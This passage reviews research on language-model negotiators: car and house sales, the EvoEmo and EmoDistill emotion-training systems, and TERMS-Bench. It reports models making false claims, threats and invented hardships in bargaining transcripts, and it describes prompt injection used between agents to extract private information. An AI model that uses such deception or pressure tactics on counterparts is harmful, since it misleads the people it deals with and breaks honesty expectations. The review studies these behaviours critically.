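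Such turns were not typical. When models conceded something they believed the counterpart wanted, their own gain was usually near zero or negative. In both one-sided conditions with Qwen3-235B, the side with the list tended to get the least back for its concessions. Qwen's sellers generally moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted, while its buyers held back what they thought the seller wanted. The sellers seem to have used the list to decide what to give away. DeepSeek-R1's sellers also made concessions without getting anything in return, but its buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's.

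A negative *g* is not always a mistake. The woman selling the bicycle cared only about price, so each of her concessions would have a positive *c* and a negative *g*, yet she still took 62.5% of the surplus. The measure also does not count what the counterpart gives back in its next offer. The comparison between conditions is therefore more informative than the level of *g*. A model that exploited its list should have got more for its concessions than one without a list, but these models tended to get less.

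### A form to fill in before every offer

If models can identify what the counterpart wants but don't ask for anything in return, a reminder might help. Cosentino and colleagues had both sides fill in a short template before every offer, naming something to concede, something to demand, and a package of the form "I'll give them ___ IF they give me ___".

The template did not make the deals more efficient. A contract is Pareto-efficient if no change would help one side without hurting the other. With lists on both sides, the average distance from the nearest such contract was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. The seller's utility rose slightly, from 0.440 to 0.463, and the buyer's fell slightly, from 0.725 to 0.696. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, but this increase is no larger than the difference between the two runs without lists. DeepSeek-R1 showed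 no clear benefit either.

In one exchange, both sides proposed sensible packages, but neither built on the other's proposal. The buyer offered to change the down payment to 15% in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller's next package included accessories but moved the trade-in value back to $5,000. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the models can state a trade but cannot yet fit it into a plan that lasts several turns.

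That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the test showed. Both sides used the template, so any advantages it gave them could have cancelled out. A test in which only the seller used the template would show whether it helps a seller who has the list.

The same test also shows that the models used the lists to reach somewhat better deals for the pair, though they failed to exploit them for their own advantage. Without the template, giving both sides a list cut the average distance from an efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053.

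### How people and models concede

In the car sale, models negotiated only with other models. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000 and the seller would take no less than $225,000, so the midpoint of the zone of possible agreement was $230,000. The human negotiations came from an earlier experiment by Heddaya and colleagues. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated 100 times against copies of themselves.

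Shah and colleagues describe each side's offers with an S-shaped curve:

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn, *y* is the offer, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The offers center on *d* and can move by *b* on either side of it. The value of *a* sets how quickly they move, and *c* helps set when. These letters are unrelated to the scores in the car sale. Older formulas can only describe concessions that speed up or slow down throughout a negotiation. This one can also describe someone who holds firm, concedes in the middle and then holds firm again.

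For example, a seller who starts near $235,000 and ends near $229,000 has a center of $232,000 and a *b* of $3,000. If the size of *a* is 1, the fast part of the curve lasts about 1.32 turns, and the price falls by at most $3,000 a turn. If the size of *a* is 0.3, the fast part lasts 4.4 turns, and the price falls by at most $900 a turn.

Two summary numbers come from the curve. Burstiness is the peak speed of concession, calculated by rescaling *a* and *b* to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations and multiplying them. The concession-rigidity index is the part of the negotiation outside the fast stretch:

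index = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*), where *T* is the number of turns.

Over six turns, the seller with the quick drop scores 0.78 and the one with the gradual drop scores 0.27. A high score means a short burst of concessions with little movement before or after it.

| Who negotiated | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
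| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People made offers centered close to $230,000 in both roles, and they settled near that price. As buyers, all four models made offers centered on $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. The models conceded much more evenly than people when buying (burstiness of 0.18 to 0.29, compared with 0.39 for people), but their pace when selling was close to the human one (0.47 to 0.51, compared with 0.51).

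A buyer can have a low rigidity score and still do well. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers had the lowest score and typically paid $225,000, which gave them the whole surplus. Sellers made the costly mistakes. Three of the four models often revealed their minimum price early when selling, although they were instructed not to.

The negotiations lasted five or six turns on average, and a curve with four parameters can fit so few offers in many ways. Taking the median over 100 negotiations helps, but the rigidity scores are still less reliable than the prices.

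Shah and colleagues also varied bargaining strength across six scenarios by giving one or both sides either good alternatives and plenty of time, or poor alternatives and a reason to hurry. A negotiator who used these facts would get a better price when in the stronger position. But with details of the house included, o4-mini reached a higher median price when the seller was weak ($235,000) than when the seller was strong ($226,300). GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios.

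The instructions may have caused some of this. In these scenarios, strong and weak buyers alike were told that their "target price is $225,000", so a buyer that kept bidding $225,000 was following its instructions. That wording does not explain why sellers under no pressure accepted that price, or why o4-mini's strong sellers did worse than its weak ones.

### Whether better models bargain better

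Shah and colleagues also claim that language models' ability to negotiate "does not improve with better models". But all four models they tested were small ones that OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025. GPT-4.1-nano came closest to the human price, even though it is smaller than GPT-4.1-mini. A comparison among small models is weak evidence of how well larger or later ones negotiate.

Newer results contradict this as a general claim. In Zhang and colleagues' test against a scripted counterpart, GPT-4o-mini took 18.9% of the surplus and Claude Opus 4.6 took 69.4%. GPT-5 outperformed the business students in Zhu and colleagues' study on price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while flagship models never did.

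A narrower version of the claim has more support. Better models do bargain better on the whole, but better knowledge of the counterpart does not seem to be the main reason. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) had models play games against an opponent that tracks how others learn, and neither larger models nor more reasoning steadily raised the payoff. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the counterpart but won only a middling share of the surplus.

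### The same gap in simpler tests

Bargaining is complicated enough that a model could know what the counterpart wants and still have trouble working out the best offer. Simpler games remove that difficulty. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models repeatedly choose between two actions against an opponent with fixed habits. The instructions gave the payoffs and the history of play. For example, action A might earn 6 points if the opponent plays left and nothing otherwise, while action B always earns 3. A player who thinks the opponent plays left 70% of the time should choose A, because it earns 4.2 points on average.

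The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical readout, to estimate the opponent's habits from the model's internal activity just before it chose. They calculated that the model would have earned more in about 95% of games if it had chosen the best action for that estimate. For Llama 3.1 70B, acting on the estimate would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's own play.

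One trivial cause of the gap between what the models inferred about the other side and how they acted was that they favored whichever action was labelled A, even when the researchers swapped the labels. A probe can also find information that the model does not use as a belief in any ordinary sense. But the gap remained when Sobotka and colleagues used the models' stated estimates, which were usually less accurate than the probe's. With GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

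*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the right belief without that belief affecting its choice. Sobotka and colleagues tested the third explanation by altering the models' internal activity to change the beliefs they represented about the opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the models' play in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which suggests that the beliefs had a weak influence on play.

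Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found evidence that some models can infer what people know but do not use this unprompted to predict what they will do. The researchers asked models two kinds of question about short stories. In a story about a used car with a hidden fault, for example, one question might ask whether the buyer knows about the fault, and another whether the buyer will pay the price or complain. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what people know but only 28.9% of the questions about what they would do, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. When the researchers reminded the model of the person's state of mind, its score on the second kind of question rose to 63.2%.

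Their three models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, so the exact figures will not carry over to leading models. A reminder also doesn't always help. In the car sale, the informed models had the lists in their instructions at every turn, and Sobotka and colleagues found that stating a model's beliefs in its instructions did not consistently improve its play.

### Weak models or obliging ones

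The strongest models might do better. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 both date from 2025, and later models have overtaken them. In Zhu and colleagues' job negotiation, copies of GPT-5 created more joint value than the students did, which they could not have done without finding good trades between terms. The scaffolding in that study also helped several weaker models, perhaps because it carried notes from round to round, while the template in the car sale called for one trade at a time. Some of the weakness Cosentino and colleagues found may therefore come from a lack of memory and planning, which newer models or better software can supply.

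Those results are about increasing the total value of a deal, but the informed seller's problem was getting a larger share of it. The evidence from stronger models on that problem is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the best possible estimate of the counterpart's hidden traits in every round, and this closed only about 1% of the gap between its results and those of an ideal player. The most direct test would be to rerun the car sale with a current leading model as the informed seller.

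Knowing the counterpart may also help little in the car sale. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes earlier work by de Jonge on tests in which, as here, each side's utility is a weighted sum. In that work, a simple program with no model of its opponent beat the best entries from an annual competition for negotiating programs. If a bargainer can win such a contest without knowing the counterpart, a list might be of little use to anyone. That could explain why a seller gains nothing from the list, but not why a buyer gains when the seller gets it.

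Another reply is that the models could have exploited the lists but were trained to be accommodating. Cosentino and colleagues' general instructions also encouraged accommodation, telling every model that "Making a deal is important!" and to seriously consider offers that seemed reasonable. All four conditions included these lines, so the lines alone cannot explain the difference between conditions. But a model inclined to close a deal can do so easily once it learns what would please the buyer.

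The difference between buyers and sellers supports this reply. Under nearly the same general instructions, Qwen3-235B held back what the counterpart wanted when buying but conceded it when selling. A model that could not hold out would have conceded in both roles. Qwen3-235B may have played the seller as a salesperson whose job is to satisfy the customer. DeepSeek-R1 was accommodating in both roles, so this behavior varies between models.

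The same habit is useful in some jobs. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) puts a model in a neutral role, where its whole task is to work out both sides' interests from a short conversation and use what it learns to benefit both people.

An agent selling a car gets the same price whether it can't exploit the information it has or merely tends not to, but the difference matters a good deal for what models could do later. Planning over many turns may take real advances, while different training or instructions can change a habit of accommodation. After training to bargain, the 30-billion-parameter buyer earned more than twice GPT-5.4's reward, so results can change a lot without a larger model. If accommodation is the main cause, a less accommodating model could exploit the buyer with the same information that these sellers left unused.

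## The view that models can be used to manipulate the other side

The informed sellers in the car sale may have given so much away only because nobody had trained them not to. According to the third view, a developer who rewards a model only for profit may end up with an agent that deceives or pressures its counterpart, even if it doesn't bargain well in other respects.

The argument starts with the text that models learn from, much of which involves selling or persuasion, such as advertisements, sales manuals, fundraising letters, and films in which one character talks another into something. A model that can continue such text can already produce a false deadline or a hard-luck story. Training for profit therefore doesn't have to invent any tactics, only find the profitable ones and make them more common. If the score counts only money, a lie is rewarded as much as an honest argument that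 earns the same amount.

The second part of the argument is about timing. Pressing a buyer who is about to accept is unnecessary and may put him off, but pressing one who is wavering may persuade him. Chatbots already learn to detect how people feel so that they can respond helpfully. An agent with that ability could press when it detects signs of hesitation. A developer can also have an agent rehearse thousands of negotiations with the kind of counterpart it will meet, which no salesperson can do.

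Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, make this case and describe a system that trains the emotions a bargaining agent displays.

### How EvoEmo evolves an emotional buyer

EvoEmo gives a buying agent an emotional policy, a rule for choosing which of seven emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral) to show in each turn. The core of the policy is a seven-by-seven table in which each row gives the probabilities of the next emotion given the current one. A sad buyer might have a 50% chance of staying sad and a 30% chance of turning neutral. The software draws the next emotion from the row for the current one and tells the model that it feels that way, and the model then writes its message and bid.

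An evolutionary search improves the table in these steps:

1. The program creates 20 policies from random sequences of emotions.
2. Each policy bargains with a seller and receives a score.
3. The best quarter survive unchanged, and policies with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the rest.
4. The program joins the start of one parent's sequence to the end of another's, and replaces some emotions at random.
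5. It counts which emotions follow which in the new sequences, moves the tables toward those counts, and starts again from step 2.

Suppose sadness occurs ten times in the new sequences and neutral follows it six times. With a small correction for rare emotions, the estimated probability is (6 + 0.1) / (10 + 0.7) = 0.57. The new entry in the table is 70% of the old entry plus 30% of this estimate. If the old entry was one in seven, it rises from 0.14 to 0.27.

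The score rewards cheap, quick deals and is zero if the talks fail. Apart from a constant weight, it is

*R* = *b* / (1 + ln *e*),

where *e* is the number of rounds and *b* is the discount as a fraction of the distance from the asking price to the seller's cost. The man who bought the bicycle got it for $85 after an opening price of $120 from a seller with a limit of $60. His *b* would be 35/60, or 0.58, and five rounds would give him a score of 0.22. Ten rounds would lower it to 0.18. What he said to get the discount doesn't enter the formula.

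Long and colleagues tested EvoEmo on 20 of the Craigslist listings that He and colleagues had collected, with prices from $50 to $5,000. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, making nine pairings. The sellers had no emotional instructions. The buyers had an evolved policy, a single fixed emotion, or no emotional instructions.

Buyers with evolved policies saved the most in all nine pairings. They closed nearly every deal and needed fewer rounds. Buyers with some fixed emotions also did better than buyers with none, so part of the effect needs no training. In a separate test of the search, savings averaged 11.4% after one generation, 35.4% after three, 41.7% after five and 40.1% after ten.

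The paper defines savings in two ways, and how good 41.7% is depends on which one is used. In the main text, savings are a cut in the asking price, so 41.7% would bring a $120 bicycle down to about $70. The appendix uses the *b* in the formula, which would bring the same bicycle down to about $95.

A more serious gap is that Long and colleagues did not test a buyer that changed emotions at random. When they varied how freely the emotion could change from turn to turn, savings rose from 18.1% at the most rigid setting to 41.5% at the most volatile, although the most volatile buyers took longer to reach a deal. Much of the apparent benefit of a well-chosen sequence may therefore come from simply varying the emotion. The final test also used the same sellers that the buyers had evolved against, and the instructions encouraged both sides to be flexible.

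### Whether recognition turned into pressure

In an appendix, Long and colleagues explain how an agent can use emotion recognition to pressure the other side. A seller can bring up scarcity when it detects hesitation, or hold its price when it detects enthusiasm. They also describe sellers that threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within a few rounds, or made false claims about a product's condition or demand. They write that the language model makes an agent capable of these tactics, the payoff gives it a reason to use them, and a long conversation gives it the opportunity.

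The experiment doesn't show this happening. Long and colleagues credit the sellers' tactics to EvoEmo's optimization, but EvoEmo optimized only the buyers. The sellers were the unmodified control group, so the optimization cannot have produced their tactics. The paper doesn't report how many threats or false claims the sellers made, or whether these followed hesitation more often than they followed something else.

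The evolved buyers are not evidence of timing either. The paper describes their policies as adapting to the conversation, but its rule for choosing an emotion uses only the emotion the buyer is already showing, not the seller's last message. The model that writes the buyer's words does see that message and might respond to hesitation in it, but so might any model.

The sellers' behavior is still concerning because they were ordinary commercial models told only to sell. Models in Zhu and colleagues' games also made false claims without being trained to deceive.

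Buyers also invented hardships. In the published transcripts, one buyer tells the seller of a $120 chandelier that paying for it will mean skipping meals, and another blames medical bills for a low bid on a $3,000 car. The sellers came down to $100 and $2,500, below the buyers' target prices of $108 and $2,700. But both buyers were clumsy manipulators. The first had just settled on $96 and the second on $2,450 when the sellers "accepted" $100 and $2,500, and both buyers thanked them and agreed to pay the higher price.

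### Teaching a small model which emotion to show and how

In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a negotiator needs skill in expressing an emotion as well as in choosing one. An angry message can contain a credible refusal or an empty ultimatum. EmoDistill therefore trains one component to choose the emotion and a second, 7-billion-parameter model to put it into words.

Both learn from recordings of negotiations. In each of four kinds of negotiation, a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, bargained against another model 100 times in each of 80 scenarios, showing emotions drawn at random from a list of 28. The researchers then scored the 8,000 recordings in two ways.

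One score is based on the offers. For each turn, it is the distance the counterpart moved toward the agent's target minus the distance the agent retreated from it, both as fractions of the original gap. If the counterpart gave up 20% of the gap and the agent gave up 5%, the turn scores 0.15. Early turns count for more, an agreement adds 2, and a breakdown subtracts 2. A judging model gives the other score. It rewards concrete proposals and leverage in each message and penalizes vagueness and giving in.

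The component that chooses emotions learns mainly from the first score. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *e*), the expected return from showing emotion *e* in dialogue state *s*, and *V*(*s*), the expected return from that state in general. It picks each emotion with a probability proportional to exp(β(*Q* − *V*)). If β is 2, an emotion with an expected return 0.5 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Unlike EvoEmo's table, this rule depends on the state of the dialogue, so it could learn to react to hesitation.

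The small model learns wording by imitating the best quarter of the recorded messages, ranked by a mix of the two scores. A second training stage makes messages more likely if the judge scored them above their scenario's average and less likely if it scored them below.

The four kinds of negotiation were debt recovery, disaster rescue, surgery scheduling and a student's sleep schedule. The table shows utility, which is the average percentage of the possible gain that the agent obtained, counting failed talks as zero.

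| Agent | Debt recovery | Disaster rescue | Surgery | Student sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no emotion instructions | 5.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 45.9 |
| Small model, untrained | 8.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 15.0 |
| Emotions picked at random | 40.6 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| Large model, learned choice of emotion | 63.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Small model, full EmoDistill | 72.2 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 52.6 |

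Each figure is an average over only 20 new scenarios. For surgery, the results are as spread out as if the trained model had won everything in nine scenarios and nothing in the other eleven. On that scale, its lead over the untrained small model amounts to about one scenario. For disaster rescue, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. For the sleep schedule, training helped the small model a great deal but put it only slightly ahead of the large one.

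The result for debt is much stronger. On 100 further debt scenarios, EmoDistill beat six versions of the small model trained with standard methods by 7 to 25 points, although two of those differences could be due to chance. It reached a utility of 68.9 against both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which it had not negotiated against in training. The untrained small model scored 27.8 against DeepSeek-V3 and 35.6 against GPT-4o.

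Much of that gain doesn't depend on choosing emotions well. Random emotions already brought utility in debt recovery to 40.6, a comparison EvoEmo doesn't include. Long and colleagues also trained the small model to imitate good messages without telling it which emotion each one expressed. Its utility was 55.0, compared with 69.8 when it was given the emotions. Emotion may have contributed even to the 55.0, because the model that wrote the imitated messages was acting out an emotion.

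After the second stage of training, the version with emotions scored 72.2 and the version without them scored 38.4. Most of that difference came from failed talks. The version with emotions closed 90% of its deals and the other closed half, but their average gains in closed deals were similar, at 80.2 and 76.7. Choosing an emotion seems to have done more to prevent talks from failing than to win extra concessions from the counterpart, which is not what one would expect if it worked mainly as pressure.

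The skill also didn't transfer well. The agent trained on debt scored only 9.8 on sleep schedules, and utility in debt recovery fell to 13.3 against a much smaller counterpart, Qwen2.5-3B. Long and colleagues suggest that agents may learn to push a number in one direction and keep doing so even when the other direction would help them. An agent that had learned general ways of bypassing a counterpart's judgment should have done better.

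In both studies, models negotiated with other models, and neither study checked whether the optimized agents' messages were true. A show of sadness that influences DeepSeek may not influence a person, and studies with human subjects are needed to find out. Long and colleagues say that EmoDistill should not be used to manipulate people or press them into decisions against their interests. They also see a defensive use, since an agent that represents a user needs to withstand emotional pressure from others.

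### The objection that this is ordinary hard bargaining

A skeptic may fairly ask why the same behavior becomes manipulation when software does it rather than a person. People haggling on Craigslist lied about having sick mothers long before anyone trained a model to sound sad. Sellers have long claimed that someone else is interested, and the counterpart can always say no.

The same standard should apply to people and software, and much of what EvoEmo and EmoDistill reward is ordinary hard bargaining. An agent that asks for a lot, concedes slowly and shows disappointment at a low offer may take most of the surplus without manipulating anyone. Hard bargaining concerns the terms a party will accept, while manipulation concerns how the counterpart comes to agree to them, so the size of the gain can't distinguish them.

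Bluffing about one's limit is a hard case to judge. A seller with a limit of $60 who says she can't go below $85 is lying, but most buyers expect sellers to overstate their limits, and a buyer can test the claim by starting to leave. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers allow for this custom. They forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but they don't ordinarily treat a claim about what settlement a client would accept as such a statement. However, a first-time buyer who doesn't know the custom and believes the $85 figure is as deceived as he would be by any other lie.

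Persuasion means giving the counterpart a reason that would still be sound if he checked it, such as a recent repair or the price of similar bicycles. Deception means giving him a false belief, and a true statement can do this if the speaker chooses it to mislead. Deception that changes his decision is manipulation, but manipulation does not require false beliefs. A speaker can also manipulate him by repeating demands until he agrees in order to end the conversation.

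Models can be manipulated in ways that wouldn't work on people. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. In some, an agent tried to extract private information from its counterpart through prompt injection, which is text written so that a model will mistake it for an instruction. Such text gives the counterpart no reason to share the information and offers nothing in return.

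Displayed emotion is harder to classify. When a person gets angry at an offer, the anger is some evidence that the offer is far from acceptable. EvoEmo picks the buyer's anger from a table, so the anger is no evidence of the buyer's limit. The tactic works when a seller mistakes the anger for such evidence and concedes. A seller who knows how the software works can ignore it.

### One hesitant buyer, three replies

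Suppose a shop's agent is asking $89 for a bicycle, and a buyer who would pay up to $100 writes that he likes it but isn't sure. He is thinking of trying another shop tomorrow, where he has a 40% chance of finding an equally good bicycle for $75. If he doesn't find one, he can come back and pay $89.

Buying now would leave him $11 better off. Waiting is worth 0.4 × $25 + 0.6 × $11, or $16.60 on average, so if a second trip costs him nothing, he should wait. The agent captures his hesitation and could respond in any of these ways:

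- (a) It cuts the price to $74. The other shop can no longer beat that, so he buys and is $26 better off. A more decided customer would have paid $89 and might resent it, but the agent has simply offered better terms.
- (b) It tells him, truthfully, that this is the last one and that another customer has arranged to collect it in the morning if he doesn't take it. If he waits, he can no longer come back for it, and waiting is worth only 0.4 × $25, or $10. He buys at $89, and he is right to. The agent has timed its remark to his hesitation, but the remark is a good reason to hurry. This is persuasion.
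- (c) It says the same thing, but the other customer doesn't exist. The buyer does the same calculation and buys at $89. In fact the bicycle would still have been there, so the lie has cost him $5.60 on average. This is deception, and because it changed his decision, it is manipulation.

Replies (b) and (c) can have identical wording and lead to the same price, and only the shop's records would show which one the agent gave. A higher utility score therefore can't establish manipulation, even if the agent used emotional language to get it.

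Reply (b) would also become deceptive if the agent knew that ten more bicycles were arriving in the morning and kept quiet about it. Every word would be true, but the buyer would wrongly believe that he had to choose today.

One useful test is whether a tactic would still work if the agent explained it. An agent can tell a hesitant buyer about a real competing customer, and the tactic still works if the agent admits it is mentioning this because the buyer seems unsure. It would fail if the agent admitted to inventing the customer. Bluffing about a limit fails the test too, which is a reason to treat it as deception that custom tolerates, and to be wary of it when the counterpart doesn't know the custom.

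### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behavior, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause someone "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to. A companion ban, with the same threshold of harm, covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

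Replies (a) and (b) are safe, and under the Act's preamble, common, lawful commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves. Reply (c) is deceptive and changed the buyer's decision, but a loss of $5.60 is too small to count as significant harm. The same trick could cross the threshold if a debt-collection agent used it to push someone into repayments that left them unable to pay the rent. EmoDistill's gains were also largest in debt recovery.

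Below that threshold, older consumer law already applies, and it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to mislead consumers into purchases they would not otherwise make, and it bans false claims that a product is available only for a very limited time. A shop that invented a rival buyer would probably break this law whether a clerk or an AI agent told the lie. But the directive covers only traders dealing with consumers, so it would not apply to a private seller or to two companies negotiating a supply contract.

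Article 5 is harder to apply when both sides use agents. It protects people's decisions, and if one agent deceives another, the person who loses money may not have made any decision about that deal. It is also unclear who would be responsible. The trade article *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* lists three candidates: the organization that deployed the agent, the company that provides the model, and whoever wrote the agent's instructions.

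### What companies ask of an agent with a client

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's account of the report, the company wanted to learn how lawyers push for their clients while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. It had also explored having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. Two open questions were how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. Anthropic declined to comment, so what these norms would forbid is not public.

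The company's own experiments are more about duties to the client. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed participants about their items, asking prices and preferred negotiating style, and the answers shaped each agent's instructions. In such an interview, a client could ask the agent to pressure the other side as easily as to be polite. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees. Colliander writes that the Swap report compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price. It suggests that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their client.

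These duties protect the person whom the agent represents. A stockbroker's duty to find the best price doesn't cover what the broker may tell the other side, whereas lawyers have rules about that. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including the other side in a negotiation. White lies and misleading but true statements count as deception. That would rule out the invented customer, the silence about ten more bicycles and even the bluff about a limit, so it is stricter than the lawyers' rule.

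The evidence so far suggests that a client would lose little to less scrupulous counterparts. In Zhu and colleagues' games, more frequent lying was associated with only a slightly larger share. Colliander reports that in Project Swap, agents told to be ruthless scored just 0.02 higher than more considerate ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

Neither result comes from agents trained to maximize profit, and such training might make dishonesty more profitable. Long and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for unethical tactics to the score that EvoEmo maximizes. If they ran the search with and without a penalty for false claims, the difference in savings would show how much of the buyers' advantage depends on lying.

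## Do conversational cues help a model or get used against it?

Emotional policies optimized for profit, like those of Long and colleagues, work only if the counterpart reacts to wording. In an ordinary negotiation, it is hard to tell whether models gain or lose by reacting, because a counterpart that sounds friendlier often makes better offers too. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues separated wording from offers by having their scripted counterpart follow the same pricing rules whether its messages revealed its stance or very little.

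### How the test separates wording from offers

An episode lasts up to ten rounds. Apart from some random noise, the fraction of the remaining distance to its limit that the script gives up with each new offer is

fraction = 0.12 + 0.28*u* + *s* − *mC*.

Here *u* is the script's urgency, from 0 to 1. The stance term *s* is +0.10 for a conciliatory counterpart, 0 for a neutral one and −0.10 for an aggressive one. *C* is the average size of the model's own recent concessions, as a share of the whole price range, and *m* sets how much less the script concedes when the model concedes quickly. If the result is below zero, the script doesn't change its offer.

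Suppose a model has been conceding 10% of the price range per round, and the counterpart's urgency is 0.5. A conciliatory counterpart with an *m* of 0.45 concedes about 32% of its remaining distance, while an aggressive one with an *m* of 1.8 concedes nothing, because 0.12 + 0.14 − 0.10 − 0.18 is below zero. A model that could distinguish them would concede in smaller steps to the aggressive one.

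OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes each message to fit a tone (friendly, neutral or tense) and a bargaining posture. When the wording is informative, a conciliatory counterpart sounds friendly in about 75% of its messages, a neutral one in 25% and an aggressive one in 2%. If all three stances are equally likely at the start, one friendly message raises the chance that the counterpart is conciliatory from 33% to about 73%, and a second raises it to about 90%.

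The script comes in six families:

| Family | How it sets its offers | What its wording reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly by its own hidden traits | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Same as Candid | Very little |
| Expressive | Reacts more to the model's recent offers | Its stance |
| Strategic | Same as Expressive | Very little |
| Stochastic | With a lot of random noise | Weak, unreliable hints |
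| Adversarial | Harshly, with 80% aggressive counterparts | Always tense and pressing |

The Candid and Taciturn counterparts follow the same pricing rules and differ only in wording. The same is true of the Expressive and Strategic counterparts. Taciturn and Strategic counterparts always sound neutral and firm, whatever their stance.

Each family appears in three situations: an ordinary negotiation, one in which the counterpart tends to be more urgent, and one in which no price suits both sides. Each combination has 100 episodes, which gives the 1,800 episodes per model.

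### Deals came easily, good prices did not

When a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models reached one at least 95% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini did so 52% of the time. When no deal made sense, the models almost never agreed to one.

Prices varied much more. Among the models that closed at least 97% of possible deals, the average share of the surplus they kept ranged from 0.522 for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. A company that chose its agent by deal rate would pick Doubao, which had the highest rate of all at 99.9%. But with a $1,000 zone of possible agreement, Doubao would keep $522 on average and Claude would keep $694.

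### The cue penalty

To measure the effect of wording, Zhang and colleagues took each model's average surplus share against the Candid and Expressive families and subtracted its average share against Taciturn and Strategic. A model that made good use of informative messages should score above zero, but all 13 models scored below zero. The paper gives a range from −0.009 for GPT-5.4 to −0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, although an appendix lists −0.072 for GPT-5.5.

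With a $1,000 bargaining zone, a penalty of −0.063 means Grok 4.20 would keep about $635 against counterparts whose messages revealed little, but $63 less, or about $572, against those whose messages revealed their stance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to cues puts the models at a disadvantage. They say that friendly messages lead a model to concede too much, and that pressing messages also make it play worse.

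Results from three simple bots cast doubt on this explanation. The bots ignore all messages and give up 1%, 10% or 30% of their remaining room with every offer. Yet the same formula gives about −0.03 for the 1% bot, −0.04 for the 10% bot and almost zero for the 30% bot. The ten language models with published results for each family average −0.04.

The likely reason is that each family had its own random draws of stance, urgency and opening price. By chance, the counterparts with informative wording may have been tougher. All 13 models faced the same draws, so they could all show a penalty even if they ignored the wording. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across 13 separate experiments. The bots' results vary too much to give a single correction, but they suggest that the random draws could account for much of the average penalty.

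The test gives stronger evidence that the models failed to benefit from useful information. Two friendly messages were enough to identify a conciliatory counterpart with 90% confidence, and knowing the stance should have helped a model decide how fast to concede. Even if the average penalty was entirely due to chance, the models did only about as well as they would have with no messages to read. Replaying the same episodes with only the messages changed would show whether the wording also cost them money.

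Similar caution applies to the Adversarial family, against which most models did worst. Its messages are hostile, but its pricing is also the harshest, and the 1% bot, which doesn't read the messages, did worst against it too.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 11 of the models and real products from Amazon. The models saw each item's description, reference price and range of past prices. The cue penalty moved toward or above zero for all 11. For Claude Opus 4.6 it shrank from −0.063 to −0.021, and for GPT-5.5 from −0.072 to −0.004. Zhang and colleagues think the reference price gave the models more reliable information than the counterpart's tone. This is plausible, but these episodes also had new limits and prices, and the comparison includes no bots, so some of the change may again be due to chance.

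### Why correct probabilities barely helped

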